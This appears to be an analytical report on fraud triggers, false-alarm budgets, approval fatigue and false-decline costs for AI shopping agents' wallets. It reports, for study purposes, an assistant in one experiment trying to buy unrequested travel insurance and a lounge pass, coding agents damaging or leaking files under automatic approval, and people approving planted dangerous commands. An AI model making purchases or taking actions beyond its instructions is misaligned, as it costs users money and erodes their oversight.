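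A provider can also lower its average fraud rate without getting better at detection. Suppose a bank has €140,000 of fraud on €200 million of payments, or 0.07%. If it attracts another €100 million of very safe payments, its rate falls to 0.047%, and it can start exempting payments up to €250. A wallet could lower its average the same way with grocery reorders, then let its agent buy from unfamiliar shops without pausing. It should measure fraud on those two kinds of purchase separately, even though European law doesn't require banks to make a similar separation.

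A 90-day average also reacts slowly when the agent changes. If a software update doubled the rate of bad purchases from 0.05% to 0.10% overnight, the average would take 18 days to reach 0.06%, even if customers reported every mistake immediately. The wallet should lower its ceiling after a major update and raise it again once the new version has a record of few bad purchases.

### What a wallet needs to measure its own rate

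Ilse's purchases alone are far too few. If a wallet has seen *n* independent purchases and none was bad, the highest true rate *p* that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Ilse makes 75 purchases in 90 days. Even if none were mistakes, that would show only that the mistake rate on her purchases is probably below 4%. Showing that it is below 0.13% would take about 2,300 purchases without a mistake, which is almost eight years of shopping at her pace. Showing that it is below 0.01% would take 30,000, or about a century. The wallet therefore has to pool its customers' purchases, so the permission it earns is based on the average customer's risk. Someone who buys unusual things from obscure shops may face a much higher risk.

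The pooled wallet from the earlier example, with 10,000 customers, records 750,000 purchases in 90 days, which is plenty, but it is hard to find out which were bad. That requires the original request as well as the payment, and PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see only the payment. Complaints also arrive late, so a quarter's figure isn't final for about four months.

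Even then it would miss mistakes that customers never reported. To find those, it could ask customers about a random 2% of completed purchases after delivery, with a question such as "Was this what you wanted?" That is 15,000 questions a quarter, or one per customer every two months, and it wouldn't delay any orders. If 9,000 customers answered and 90 said no, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a likely range of 0.8% to 1.2%. This estimate would be too high if people with a complaint were more likely to answer, which they may be. The rate by value would be less precise, because a few expensive mistakes could account for much of the total.

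## How often purchase triggers raise false alarms

How many of a wallet's questions are worth asking depends heavily on how rare bad purchases are.

### From base rate to precision

Call the base rate *b*, the recall *R* and the false alarm rate *F*. A share *bR* of all purchases is bad and paused, and a share (1 − *b*)*F* is wanted and paused. Precision is the first as a share of both:

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

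According to the EBA and ECB, 0.068% of remote card payments in Europe were fraudulent in 2024, measured by number rather than value. Suppose a rule pauses 80% of fraudulent payments and 5% of legitimate ones. In a million payments, it would pause 544 of the 680 fraudulent ones and 49,966 of the 999,320 legitimate ones. About one pause in 93 would be for a fraudulent payment.

At 25 purchases a month, Ilse would answer about 15 questions a year. On average, all but one of the questions she answered in six years would be false alarms.

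Better recall hardly helps. If the rule caught every fraud, one pause in 74 would be bad. Fewer false alarms help a great deal, as does a higher base rate:

| Base rate | Precision with 5% false alarms | With 1% | With 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.068% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 35% |
| 1% | 14% | 45% | 89% |
| 5% | 46% | 81% | 98% |

All figures here assume that the rule catches 80% of bad purchases. If bad purchases were as common as card fraud, half of the paused purchases would be bad only if the rule paused no more than about 1 in 1,840 wanted purchases.

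### Nobody knows the base rate for agents

The 0.068% figure includes only fraud, so the true share of bad purchases by agents could be many times higher. Ilse's 1% is a guess, and there seems to be no public figure to replace it. American Express now covers its customers against errors by AI agents, so it has a reason to measure that share. When Fortune (2026) asked what this coverage would cost, the company said that agents will improve and that confident customers will spend more through its network.

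Data on software agents paying for online services hint at how often faults cause bad purchases. Srivastava and Paul found that 20.3% of the real settlements behind Agentic Commerce Bench failed. Their simulated agents retry 70% of failed payments, and 65% of those retries pay twice. Together, these rates imply double payments on roughly 9% of settlements, without any fraud. Shops and card networks have better protection against duplicates, so Ilse's rate should be far lower, but ordinary software faults could easily cause her more bad purchases than fraud does.

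The base rate will also change. If better agents cut it from 1% to 0.2%, the precision of the rule with 5% false alarms would fall from 14% to 3%. Unless the wallet adjusts its rules, Ilse would get almost as many questions as before and find them more annoying, because fewer would be worth her time.

### How triggers add up

A wallet with several triggers pauses a purchase if any one of them fires. If the triggers are independent, the combined false alarm rate is

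F = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − Fₖ)

If seven independent triggers each raise a false alarm on 10% of ordinary purchases, the chance that at least one does so on a given purchase is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. Together they would interrupt Ilse 13 times a month, even though each trigger's rate looks tolerable alone. To keep the combined rate at 10%, each trigger's rate would have to stay at about 1.5%.

Real triggers overlap, which lowers the total somewhat. The total would be 10% if all seven always fired on the same purchases, and 70% if no two ever did. When Srivastava and Paul fitted seven detectors separately to 10% each, the total was 47%, so their detectors overlapped only a little.

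Extra triggers also raise recall. If each of the seven independently catches 30% of bad purchases, together they catch 92%. But if 1% of purchases are bad, precision falls from 2.9% with one trigger to 1.7% with all seven, because each added trigger catches fewer bad purchases that the others missed.

The developer can limit false alarms by setting a *false-alarm budget*, the largest share of wanted purchases that the whole system may pause. For Ilse, two questions a month would be a budget of 8%. The developer combines the triggers into one score, calculates it for a large set of purchases known to be wanted, and sets the cutoff so that no more than 8% of them score above it. Adding a trigger then can't increase the number of interruptions, although it can change which purchases cause them.

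### What a budget buys in Agentic Commerce Bench

Agentic Commerce Bench, which appeared in September 2026, tests this approach on synthetic traffic. Srivastava and Paul based the traffic on 1,647 operations offered by real online services and 1,068 real settlements. They gave each simulated agent a limit between 2.5 and 12 times its typical spending, so that no single amount would separate honest payments from fraud.

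The benchmark has twenty classes of fraud. Six break a rule outright, for example by exceeding the agent's limit. In four, each payment looks acceptable but the pattern is wrong. Another six involve a genuine seller who takes too much, and the last four begin with the agent's instructions or reasoning.

The cutoffs came only from honest training traffic, with a budget of 10% of sessions for review and 1% for blocking. In separate test traffic, the system flagged 6.5% of honest sessions, well within the 10% budget. It flagged 7.6% and 7.2% in two repetitions with new agents. In those repetitions, the system also blocked 1.9% and 1.5% of honest sessions, above the 1% budget, because many honest sessions shared the highest score and no useful cutoff could separate them.

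Srivastava and Paul then refitted the same detectors to other budgets:

| False-alarm budget | Recall across all classes |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 26% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 69% |

Raising the false alarm budget from 5% to 10% allowed twice as many false alarms and caught nothing more, so it is worth trying several budgets before choosing one. A vendor's recall figure means little without the false alarm rate.

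Pooled recall hides large differences between the classes. At the 10% budget, the results included:

| Simulated fraud | Sessions flagged |
|---|---:|
| Payment above the agent's limit | 90% |
| Amounts that creep upwards | 89% |
| Payments split to stay under a limit | 53% |
| Fees that appear one at a time | 43% |
| Unusually rapid payments | 11% |
| Overcharging by a genuine seller | 3% |
| Invented fee | 0% |

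The system flagged eight of the twenty classes no more often than it flagged honest sessions. These were overcharging, price discrimination, invented fees, out-of-category purchases, substituted payees, rotating payees, disguised services, and sellers who secretly deliver a cheaper version. The last was a deliberate control, since none of the detectors had information that could reveal it.

Each class has so few sessions that the margin of error is up to 19 percentage points either way, so the true figure for split payments could be anywhere from about a third to nearly three-quarters. The gap between splitting and overcharging is still too wide to be chance. A plausible explanation is that splitting leaves several related payments in the agent's history, whereas a single overcharge looks like a legitimate price change.

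In this traffic, 14.6% of honest purchases cost over 15% more than the quote, 4.8% cost over 45% more, and one cost more than twice as much. The simulated overcharges ranged from 15% to 70%. To stay within the 10% limit on false alarms, the price check had to allow increases of up to 45%. Catching more of the overcharging would have meant refusing about a fifth of legitimate traffic. Srivastava and Paul expect overcharging to be easier to detect at an ordinary checkout, where the shop ties its quote to a particular order and software can compare the two.

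### When a review costs more than the payment

The median payment in the real traffic was $0.007. Srivastava and Paul assumed that a human review costs $1, or 143 times as much. Running the detectors over the test traffic would have cost $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect $18 of payments. Even at ten cents a review, the total cost would have been 1.3 times the value of the payments.

With larger payments the problem disappears. Keeping the $1 review, they calculated the total cost, including fraud that got through, as a multiple of the money protected:

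| Median payment | Cost as a multiple of payments |
|---:|---:|
| $0.007 | 7.2 |
| $0.05 | 1.2 |
| $0.50 | 0.30 |
| $5.00 | 0.22 |
| $500 | 0.21 |

Reviews break even at a median payment of about $0.05. Above about $0.50, the missed fraud costs more than the reviews. Agents that pay fractions of a cent for data therefore need a different rule, such as reviewing the agent itself after enough suspicious payments.

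Ilse's median purchase is €30, which is enough to justify the time she spends reviewing it. But she isn't paid for that time and it won't appear in the wallet's accounts, so a developer who counts only the company's own expenses has little reason to ask her fewer questions.

These results need some caution because Srivastava and Paul wrote both the frauds and the detectors, the frauds don't adapt to the defence, and one customer made 81.6% of the real payments. Their employer also has a commercial interest, since Gordon AI (2026) publishes trained fraud-detection models alongside the benchmark. That might tempt them to overstate the problem, but they also report that their own detectors fail on eight classes. The benchmark is decent evidence that false alarms compound across separate triggers and that overcharges are hard to tell from honest price changes, but it can't provide a false alarm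 rate for household shopping.

### What repeated questions do to attention

A rule's recall has to be discounted for the questions that users get wrong:

share of bad purchases prevented = recall × share of paused bad purchases the user refuses

Users may approve many of the bad purchases that a trigger pauses. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions by a simulated office agent. Given a conventional prompt with a short description, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the harmless ones. If a trigger paused 80% of bad purchases and users refused 45% of those, only 36% of bad purchases would be prevented.

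Half of the requests in that study were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. In real use almost every request is harmless, and people are worse at noticing rare things. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most one search in ten. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) connects these misses to lapses of attention. A rule that is right once in 93 pauses leaves many chances for such lapses.

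Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest experiment on repeated prompts, which concerns coding agents. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

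Anthropic was promoting that automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no real files to lose, and those who reached 50 prompts may already have been the quickest to click. Even so, a 17% refusal rate near the start is very low, and fatigue can't explain much of it.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, a study of warnings to doctors, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) separate two possible causes of alert fatigue. One is overload, when there is too much to read at once, and the other is desensitisation, when someone has seen the same warning many times before. Ilse might see five questions a month, so overload seems unlikely, but she may well stop reading them after her fortieth "new merchant" question.

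People may also become habituated to approving AI agents' work in slower settings, such as code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents over about seven months. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% in their first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. This is only suggestive evidence of habituation, because the agents' code may have improved enough to justify more approvals.

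Some users switch on automatic approval to escape constant prompts. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of these cases, and prompts that didn't tell the user what a command would do contributed to 31. These counts don't measure the risk of switching prompts off, because people who did so without trouble had nothing to report.

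Asking a reviewer more questions can make a system less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 questions, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further question, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending the reviewer all 125 test actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. When the reviewer stayed perfectly reliable for 50 questions instead of 25, the best share of actions to send was 72%.

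Turan simulates reviewers with equations that assume they tire, and the result follows fairly directly from that assumption. Two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, so the best share for ordinary shopping would be far lower than 64%. The simulation is useful mainly for showing that a question about a harmless action uses up attention that a later question may need, even when the user answers correctly.

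Better questions also help people reject unsafe requests. When Hossain and colleagues showed people the user's original instruction, the relevant history and a one-sentence summary of the consequence, approvals of unsafe requests fell from 55% to 24%. Most of the improvement came from the added information, and the benefit of organising it well was uncertain. The median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds, and approvals of harmless requests fell to 86%. Ilse could spare half a minute twice a month, but probably not 25 times a month.

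A wallet could also occasionally test Ilse, for example with a fake bad purchase, and tell her afterwards whether she spotted it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that tests like this reduced misses when people searched for a rare letter on a screen. The benefit depended on how often the tests contained that letter. Practice with fake shops might therefore not help her much to notice a duplicate order, and every test would interrupt her again.

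### Why an approval doesn't prove a false alarm

A developer will be tempted to count each approval as a false alarm and each refusal as a bad purchase caught. Both counts can be badly wrong. Take a rule that pauses 105 purchases, 6 of them bad, and suppose users answer as the volunteers did with the conventional prompt:

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad purchases | 3.3 | 2.7 | 6 |
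| Wanted purchases | 90.8 | 8.2 | 99 |
| Total | 94.1 | 10.9 | 105 |

The developer would record 11 bad purchases caught, but about three-quarters of those refusals stopped something the user wanted. The developer would also record more than half of the purchases that really were bad as false alarms.

People also approve purchases they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant tried to add $12 travel insurance and buy a $25 airport lounge pass, neither of which was part of the task. Among participants who had to answer a question about every action, 35% approved the insurance and 32% the lounge pass. Among those who had written their own rules beforehand and whose rules led the assistant to ask, 61% approved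 each purchase.

How to count these approvals is unclear. The prompts described the purchases accurately, so someone who read one and liked the idea of insurance did not make a bad purchase, even though the agent overstepped, while someone who clicked without reading may have made one. The money was imaginary, which probably made people more willing to approve. But participants' stated wishes were not a reliable guide either. When asked about actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, they approved 24 of 56.

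An approval may mean that the user already wanted the item, decided they wanted it only when asked, believed a misleading description, or didn't read the question. To tell these apart, the wallet needs evidence from after the purchase, such as returns, complaints and customers' answers to follow-up questions once the order has arrived. It should also follow up some refusals. If Ilse refuses an order and buys the same thing from the same shop an hour later, the pause was almost certainly a false alarm.

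### Replaying past purchases before launch

A developer can estimate the false alarm rate before interrupting anyone, by running the rule over purchases that people have already made. The software goes through them in date order and judges each one only against those that came before. (If it built the baseline from the whole history first, no merchant would ever look new.)

Suppose Ilse's wallet uses her first 100 purchases as a starting baseline and replays the next 100, all of which she was happy to keep:

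| Trigger | Pauses in 100 purchases |
|---|---:|
| New merchant | 24 |
| Amount above €100 | 6 |
| Largest purchase so far | 1 |
| Any of the three | 26 |

The separate counts add up to 31, but some orders were counted twice. Four of the six orders above €100 came from new merchants, and the largest order was also one of those six. Without the double counting, there would be 26 pauses over four months, or six or seven a month, far above her budget of two. If only six of the 24 orders from new merchants cost more than €50, including the four above €100, then limiting the merchant trigger to orders above €50 would reduce the total to eight, or two a month, which meets her budget.

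The rule fits these purchases partly by luck, because the developer chose €50 after looking at them. It will probably do a little worse on the next hundred. With eight pauses in 100 purchases, the true rate could also plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. A wallet provider with many customers can avoid both problems by choosing the cutoffs using one group's purchases and testing them on another's.

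Recall is harder to measure by replaying past purchases, because few of them are known to be bad. Similarly, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports testing an automatic check on 10,000 real actions to measure false alarms, but on only 52 real harmful ones to measure misses. A quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the harmful ones. Adding a slower second check of the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 0.4% is fairly precise, but with only 52 harmful actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

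The developer can get more cases by planting bad purchases in real histories, such as a second copy of last week's order, ten packs instead of one, or a €38 sale by an unknown shop. The developer should report results separately for each type, because a combined rate would depend on how many of each were planted. The planted cases also have to resemble honest purchases. If every planted overcharge were 80% above the quote and honest prices never rose by more than 20%, any cutoff in between would look perfect. For this reason, Srivastava and Paul required every class to overlap somewhat with honest traffic.

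Replaying past purchases to test the triggers has limits that more data won't remove. The purchases Ilse made herself may not resemble the ones her agent will make. Card records contain no carts or quotes, so they can't test the cart-change trigger. Any bad purchase that nobody noticed at the time will count as wanted, so pausing it will count as a false alarm. A replay also can't show how people would have answered the questions.

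Before turning the pauses on, the wallet can run the rule silently on live purchases and record which ones it would have held. This test would include the retries, substitutions and changing prices that old card records leave out.

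## What false declines cost and where to set the threshold

Once a developer knows how many wanted purchases a rule will hold up, the next step is to estimate the cost of each mistake. Most of the evidence comes from false declines by banks and shops.

### Who pays for a false decline

Suppose Ilse's bank wrongly refuses a €100 order. She might try again, use another card, buy from another shop, ring the bank or give up. If a second attempt works, the merchant loses nothing. If she goes elsewhere, the merchant loses its profit, perhaps €10, but still has the goods. Her bank loses its fee if she uses another bank's card, and pays for the call if she rings. Ilse loses some time and may pay a higher price.

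*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017), a study of card data from the Spanish bank BBVA, estimates what a false decline costs the bank. It assumes that half of the refused sales succeed on a second try and that the bank loses a 1.75% fee on the rest. A false decline of €100 then costs the bank about €0.88, while a missed fraud of €100 costs it the full amount. If Ilse's time isn't counted, a bank would save money by refusing up to 114 legitimate payments to stop one fraud of the same size, while a merchant with a 10% margin would break even at nine. The merchant loses €10 on each lost sale and €90 worth of goods on each fraud.

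The bank's calculation also omits lost customers. In the survey behind Javelin's *Overcoming False Positives* (2015), 32% of cardholders with a falsely declined payment said they stopped buying from that merchant, 26% said they bought less and 42% said they changed nothing. Javelin also reported that 39% said they had abandoned the card. People may exaggerate their reactions in a survey, but losing even a few customers could cost a bank more than the fees.

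### Where "13 times more than fraud" comes from

The often-repeated claim that false declines cost 13 times as much as fraud comes from the same Javelin report. Javelin, a US research firm, surveyed 3,200 consumers online in November 2014 and combined their answers with its own sales forecasts. It estimated that banks and merchants refused 127 million legitimate payments that year, worth $118 billion, compared with $9 billion lost to fraud. Riskified, which sells fraud screening to online shops, sponsored the report.

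Javelin called the whole $118 billion a loss, without subtracting payments that succeeded on a second attempt or purchases that people made elsewhere. More than half of the declines happened in physical shops, where many customers could have used another card.

The total looks too high. It works out to about $3,560 a year for each of the 33 million people affected, but about 60% of them reported less than $250, so the rest would have to average more than $8,500.

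A later report from the research firm Aite gave a larger multiple. It projected $443 billion of false declines by 2021, nearly 70 times its figure of $6.4 billion for e-commerce fraud. ClearSale, another seller of fraud screening, sponsored the report and promotes it in *False Declines Lead to More Losses than Fraud*. But the two figures may not cover the same payments. According to The Paypers, Aite's earlier estimates of $264 billion for 2016 and $331 billion for 2018 combined in-store and online sales, and $443 billion roughly continues that trend. If the $443 billion also includes both, the multiple compares false declines on all card payments with fraud on online payments only.

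After a merger, the same firm, by then called Aite-Novarica Group, put false declines in US e-commerce at $11.1 billion for 2021, or 1.16% of sales. That is one-fortieth of the earlier projection for the same year.

Some estimates of declines also include correct refusals. Rolfe, in *Solving the Card Not Present false decline puzzle*, reports the payments company Ethoca's estimate that banks and merchants refuse $145.9 billion of online card purchases a year worldwide. The total includes refusals for any reason, and most were for insufficient funds.

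### What better figures show

No central bank seems to publish an estimate of false declines, so the best recent figures come from merchant surveys. Most of these surveys have a sponsor with something to sell.

In *E-Commerce Fraud Landscape and Trends*, Mattei and Inhofe (2024) interviewed 200 US and UK merchants for Datos Insights (formerly Aite-Novarica). They put false declines at 1.51% of online sales, about six times the fraud that merchants had to bear (0.249%). These merchants most often identified a false decline when a second attempt succeeded, so some of the sales they counted were not lost, while customers who left without trying again are harder to count.

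The ratio also compares lost sales, rather than lost profit, with fraud losses. A merchant with a 10% margin that loses 1.51% of its sales loses profit equal to about 0.15% of sales, which is less than it loses to fraud. With a 40% margin, the lost profit is about 0.6% of sales, more than twice its fraud losses. Lost future business would raise both profit figures.

Most merchants in Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) put false declines in the higher range mentioned earlier, 2% to 10%, and they estimated that 3.5% of the orders they accepted were fraudulent. By these estimates, false declines and accepted fraud affect about the same number of orders. Mattei and Inhofe found that merchants' guesses are unreliable, however. In their data, 53% of merchants thought they had a false decline rate below 1%, but only 34% actually did.

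Only one of these studies, *Black Boxes and Paradoxes* (Scrase, Ly and colleagues, 2020), separates sales that went to competitors from sales that were lost altogether. It used data from more than 5,000 consumers and 1,500 merchants in the US, UK, France and Germany. Oxford Economics, which worked on the study with the payment processor Checkout.com, estimated false declines at $20.3 billion a year. Of this, $12.7 billion went to competitors, so merchants as a group lost only the other $7.6 billion, and the consumers who gave up those purchases kept their money. An update, *Checkout.com research finds US businesses lag behind in payment performance*, puts false declines in 2022 at 2.1% of revenue for US businesses and 1% to 1.3% for European ones.

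Merchants seem to wrongly refuse roughly 1% to 2% of their online sales by value. The lost revenue is several times their fraud losses, but the lost profit is much closer to those losses.

### Why a pause costs less than a decline

A decline ends the attempt, while a pause keeps the cart ready so Ilse can approve the purchase with a tap. She also knows things the bank doesn't, such as whether she asked for the cartridges.

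A security check is somewhere between the two. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (Din, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) studied apps that ask suspicious users to scan their payment card instead of blocking them. This recovers most wrongly flagged users, but a clumsy check can still turn them away. Users gave up on 15% of the 3.5 million card scans, after an average of 16 seconds on Android and 21 seconds on iPhones. On the slowest Android phones, only 32% of scans succeeded.

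A pause also becomes a decline if nobody answers in time. If Ilse is asleep when concert tickets go on sale, they may sell out before she sees the question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that incurs one penalty for submitting a question and another for each period it waits for a reply. The agent can first search for the answer itself. In one example, it asks immediately if the penalty for submitting a question is 1.5 units or less, but only after three failed searches if the penalty is 8, and after six if it is 60. A wallet's automatic checks on a new shop are a similar search.

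### When an agent's purchase fails unseen

A person whose card is declined at the checkout knows at once. PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce May Force New Focus on False Declines* points out that a customer using an agent may never see the checkout, and that the agent may drop the purchase, switch to another merchant or change what it buys. The article has no measurements, but the argument is sound. Suppose a bank declines a €36 order for Ilse's cartridges, and her agent buys them elsewhere for €39.50. She sees a successful order under her €40 ceiling and has no reason to suspect she overpaid.

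The merchant may not notice its mistake either, because if the agent goes straight to another shop, the merchant has no second attempt to count.

The agent should therefore record each refusal, including the shop, the price, any reason it received and what it did next. The wallet can add a line to the receipt, such as "Your bank refused a cheaper order for €36." If the replacement order costs noticeably more, the wallet should pause it and let Ilse retry the original.

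### Comparing the expected loss with the cost of asking

The wallet can now compare what a pause costs with what it saves. For a given purchase, let

- *p* be the probability that it is bad
- *L* be the loss if it is bad and goes through
- *q* be the chance that the user refuses a bad purchase when asked
- *c* be the cost of asking
- *r* be the chance that a pause loses a wanted purchase
- *G* be the value the user loses if that happens

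Letting the purchase through costs *pL* on average. Pausing it costs *c*, plus the loss from bad purchases that the user approves anyway, plus the value of wanted purchases that fall through. A pause is worthwhile when

pL > c + p(1 − q)L + (1 − p)rG

Subtracting p(1 − q)L from both sides gives

p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × r × G

In the simplest case, asking the user costs €0.50, the user catches every bad purchase, no wanted purchase is lost, and a bad purchase costs its full price. The wallet should then pause any purchase above €0.50/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the purchase is bad. The threshold is €250 if *p* is 0.2% and €50 if it is 1%.

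Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, derive the same rule for banks. In their example, a €1,000 payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, and contacting the customer costs €10. The expected loss from letting the payment through is €100, so the bank should act even though it is probably legitimate.

### What fixed limits and anomaly triggers leave out

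If every purchase were equally likely to be bad, the best rule would be a fixed limit. With Ilse's base rate of 1%, that limit would be €50. If every bad purchase cost the same, only the probability would matter, and an anomaly trigger that tracked it well would be enough. Real purchases differ in both respects, as these four orders by Jonas show (the probabilities are made up):

| Order | Chance it is bad | Expected loss | €100 limit | Anomaly trigger | Expected-loss rule |
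|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| €140 of groceries, a normal amount | 0.1% | €0.14 | Pauses | Goes through | Goes through |
| €12 phone case, four times his usual price | 1% | €0.12 | Goes through | Pauses | Goes through |
| €80 of phone credit, eight times his usual amount | 3% | €2.40 | Goes through | Pauses | Pauses |
| €900 flight, normal for his travel | 0.2% | €1.80 | Pauses | Goes through | Pauses |

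The fixed limit asks about the groceries and misses the phone credit. The anomaly trigger asks about a €12 phone case and misses the flight. (The European ceilings on payments without an identity check also allow larger amounts where fraud is rarer, but in steps.)

In the BBVA study, a model with a cutoff based only on the probability of fraud cost the bank €678,283 in missed fraud and lost fees on about 1.85 million test payments. Multiplying each probability by the payment amount and choosing a new cutoff reduced the cost to €255,066. The model still missed 4,729 frauds, compared with 5,247 before, but they were much smaller. It also raised about 80,000 more false alarms, which look cheap only because the study counts just the bank's lost fees for each one.

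*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026), which describes a system that Amazon uses, warns that if a shop multiplies price by the probability of fraud, an expensive order will nearly always exceed the cutoff, so the shop will keep delaying its best legitimate customers. The paper's own formula adds the shop's profit margin and the cost of annoying an honest buyer. For a €250 order with a 10% margin, a €5 investigation and a €10 cost for annoying the buyer, the shop would investigate only if the probability of fraud were above about 15%.

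Ilse's threshold for the same €250 order was 0.2%. Much of the difference comes from lost margin, because the formula counts no profit from an honest order that the shop investigates. The formula is therefore closer to a rule for declining orders than for pausing them. A wallet can pause purchases at much lower probabilities, provided most of them still go through.

### How refunds and the value of time move the threshold

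The €0.50 is roughly what 90 seconds cost someone who values their time at €20 an hour. Reading a clear question might take half a minute, and the rest allows for finding the phone and getting back to work. Changing one assumption at a time gives these thresholds:

| Assumption | Threshold at 0.2% | Threshold at 1% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simplest case | €250 | €50 |
| Time worth €10 an hour | €125 | €25 |
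| Time worth €60 an hour | €750 | €150 |
| User refuses only 45% of bad purchases | €556 | €111 |
| 90% chance of a refund, with €10 of trouble | €2,400 | €400 |
| 2% of wanted purchases lost, each worth a quarter of its price | Never pause | €99 |

Refund rights make the biggest difference at a 1% probability. If Ilse can recover her money with probability ρ, and trying costs her *h* in postage and time, then

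L = (1 − ρ) × price + h

The threshold should therefore be much higher for shoes that she can return than for gift cards or a bank transfer, where ρ may be close to zero. The chance of a refund also depends on what went wrong. Her bank should refund a payment made by a thief, but if the agent buys the wrong cartridge, she has to rely on the shop's returns policy, and she won't get a refund for an overcharge she never notices.

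The 45% comes from an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which volunteers refused that share of unsafe requests and about 8% of harmless ones. If Ilse refused 8% of the wanted purchases that the wallet paused, but later reordered three out of four of those she refused, she would lose 2% of the wanted purchases it paused. If each lost purchase was worth 25% more to her than its price, pausing would cost her about 0.5% of the price, in addition to her time. With a 0.2% probability of a bad purchase, asking her would then not be justified at any price.

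People also differ in how much a loss hurts. Someone on a tight budget might count each lost euro double, which halves the threshold in the simplest case. The wallet could ask new users, "Would you rather answer ten questions or risk losing €5?" A user who finds the two equally bad is putting the cost of each question at €0.50.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Höppner and colleagues stress that the rule needs calibrated probabilities. About one in 100 purchases that the wallet scores at 1% should turn out to be bad. If only one in 500 does, the wallet will start asking at €50 instead of €250. A new wallet has too few known bad purchases to check this well.

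Some evidence suggests that a simple budget of questions can work better than a calculation based on poor estimates. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested agents that asked a question only when they expected the answer to make them sufficiently more certain of what the user needed. Agents with a budget of questions earned 3 to 4 more reward points while taking up the same expected amount of the user's attention. The test did not account for the money at stake, so it is only indirect evidence about purchases. Still, Ilse's wallet could rank her purchases by expected loss and ask about roughly the top two each month. The ranking would stay the same even if every probability were five times too high.

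The expected-loss rule can also miss rare but severe losses. If an €8,000 purchase has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being bad, the expected loss is €0.40 and the rule lets it through, but most people would still want to be asked. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) limits the chance of a severe loss separately, alongside the average harm from interruptions and mistakes. The simplest version for a wallet is to keep the expected-loss rule and also ask about any purchase at or above a fixed amount that the user could not comfortably lose.

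## Baselines when an agent changes how a person shops

The probabilities in the expected-loss rule come from a baseline, and Ilse's baseline is mostly purchases she made herself. Her agent shops differently. It can search twenty shops for one item, buy at 03:00 because a price has just dropped, combine three small orders to save on delivery, or split one order between two shops. She might be happy with all of these purchases, but they could set off triggers for new merchants, odd hours, large amounts and split purchases. Automatic reorders are less likely to set off these triggers because they go to the same shop for about the same amount every few weeks.

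Agents' orders also seem to be larger. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) puts the average agent order this peak season at $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases, at merchants in the company's fraud prevention network. If Ilse's purchases grew in the same proportion, her median would rise from €30 to about €67. About 2.3% of her purchases would then exceed her logarithmic cutoff of €331, instead of 0.13%, and she would have seven pauses a year instead of one every two and a half years. However, shoppers may be giving agents their more expensive purchases, so the figures don't show that agents make people spend more.

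### When the signs of a person disappear

Banks and shops also look for signs that a person is at the screen, such as typing rhythm and browsing pace. An agent that orders through a protocol produces none of these signs, and one that operates a web browser types and browses differently from a person. Forter reports that only 20% of agent orders in the week of 23 November went through a commerce protocol. Most of the rest presumably used checkout pages built for people.

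*AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions seen by the security company Arkose Labs carried no verified identity. A bank or shop will therefore often mix Ilse's purchases and her agent's into one history. Her wallet can separate them because it has a record of which credentials it released to the agent.

According to Vorniceanu (2025), staff at Riskified, the fraud-screening company that sponsored Javelin's report, placed a deliberately suspicious order through an AI channel, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. They used a new fake email address, a debit card with the wrong billing address, a different delivery address, and a VPN to disguise their location. The order went through without an extra check. When they placed a second order on the same merchant's own website, the site declined it and blocked the account.

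This is one pair of orders at one merchant, and the site may have reacted to the second order partly because of the first. Software can detect that two addresses differ whether or not a person places the order. A likely explanation is that the merchant's usual screening did not cover the new channel, or did not receive the same data from it. That is a serious gap, but the merchant could fix it.

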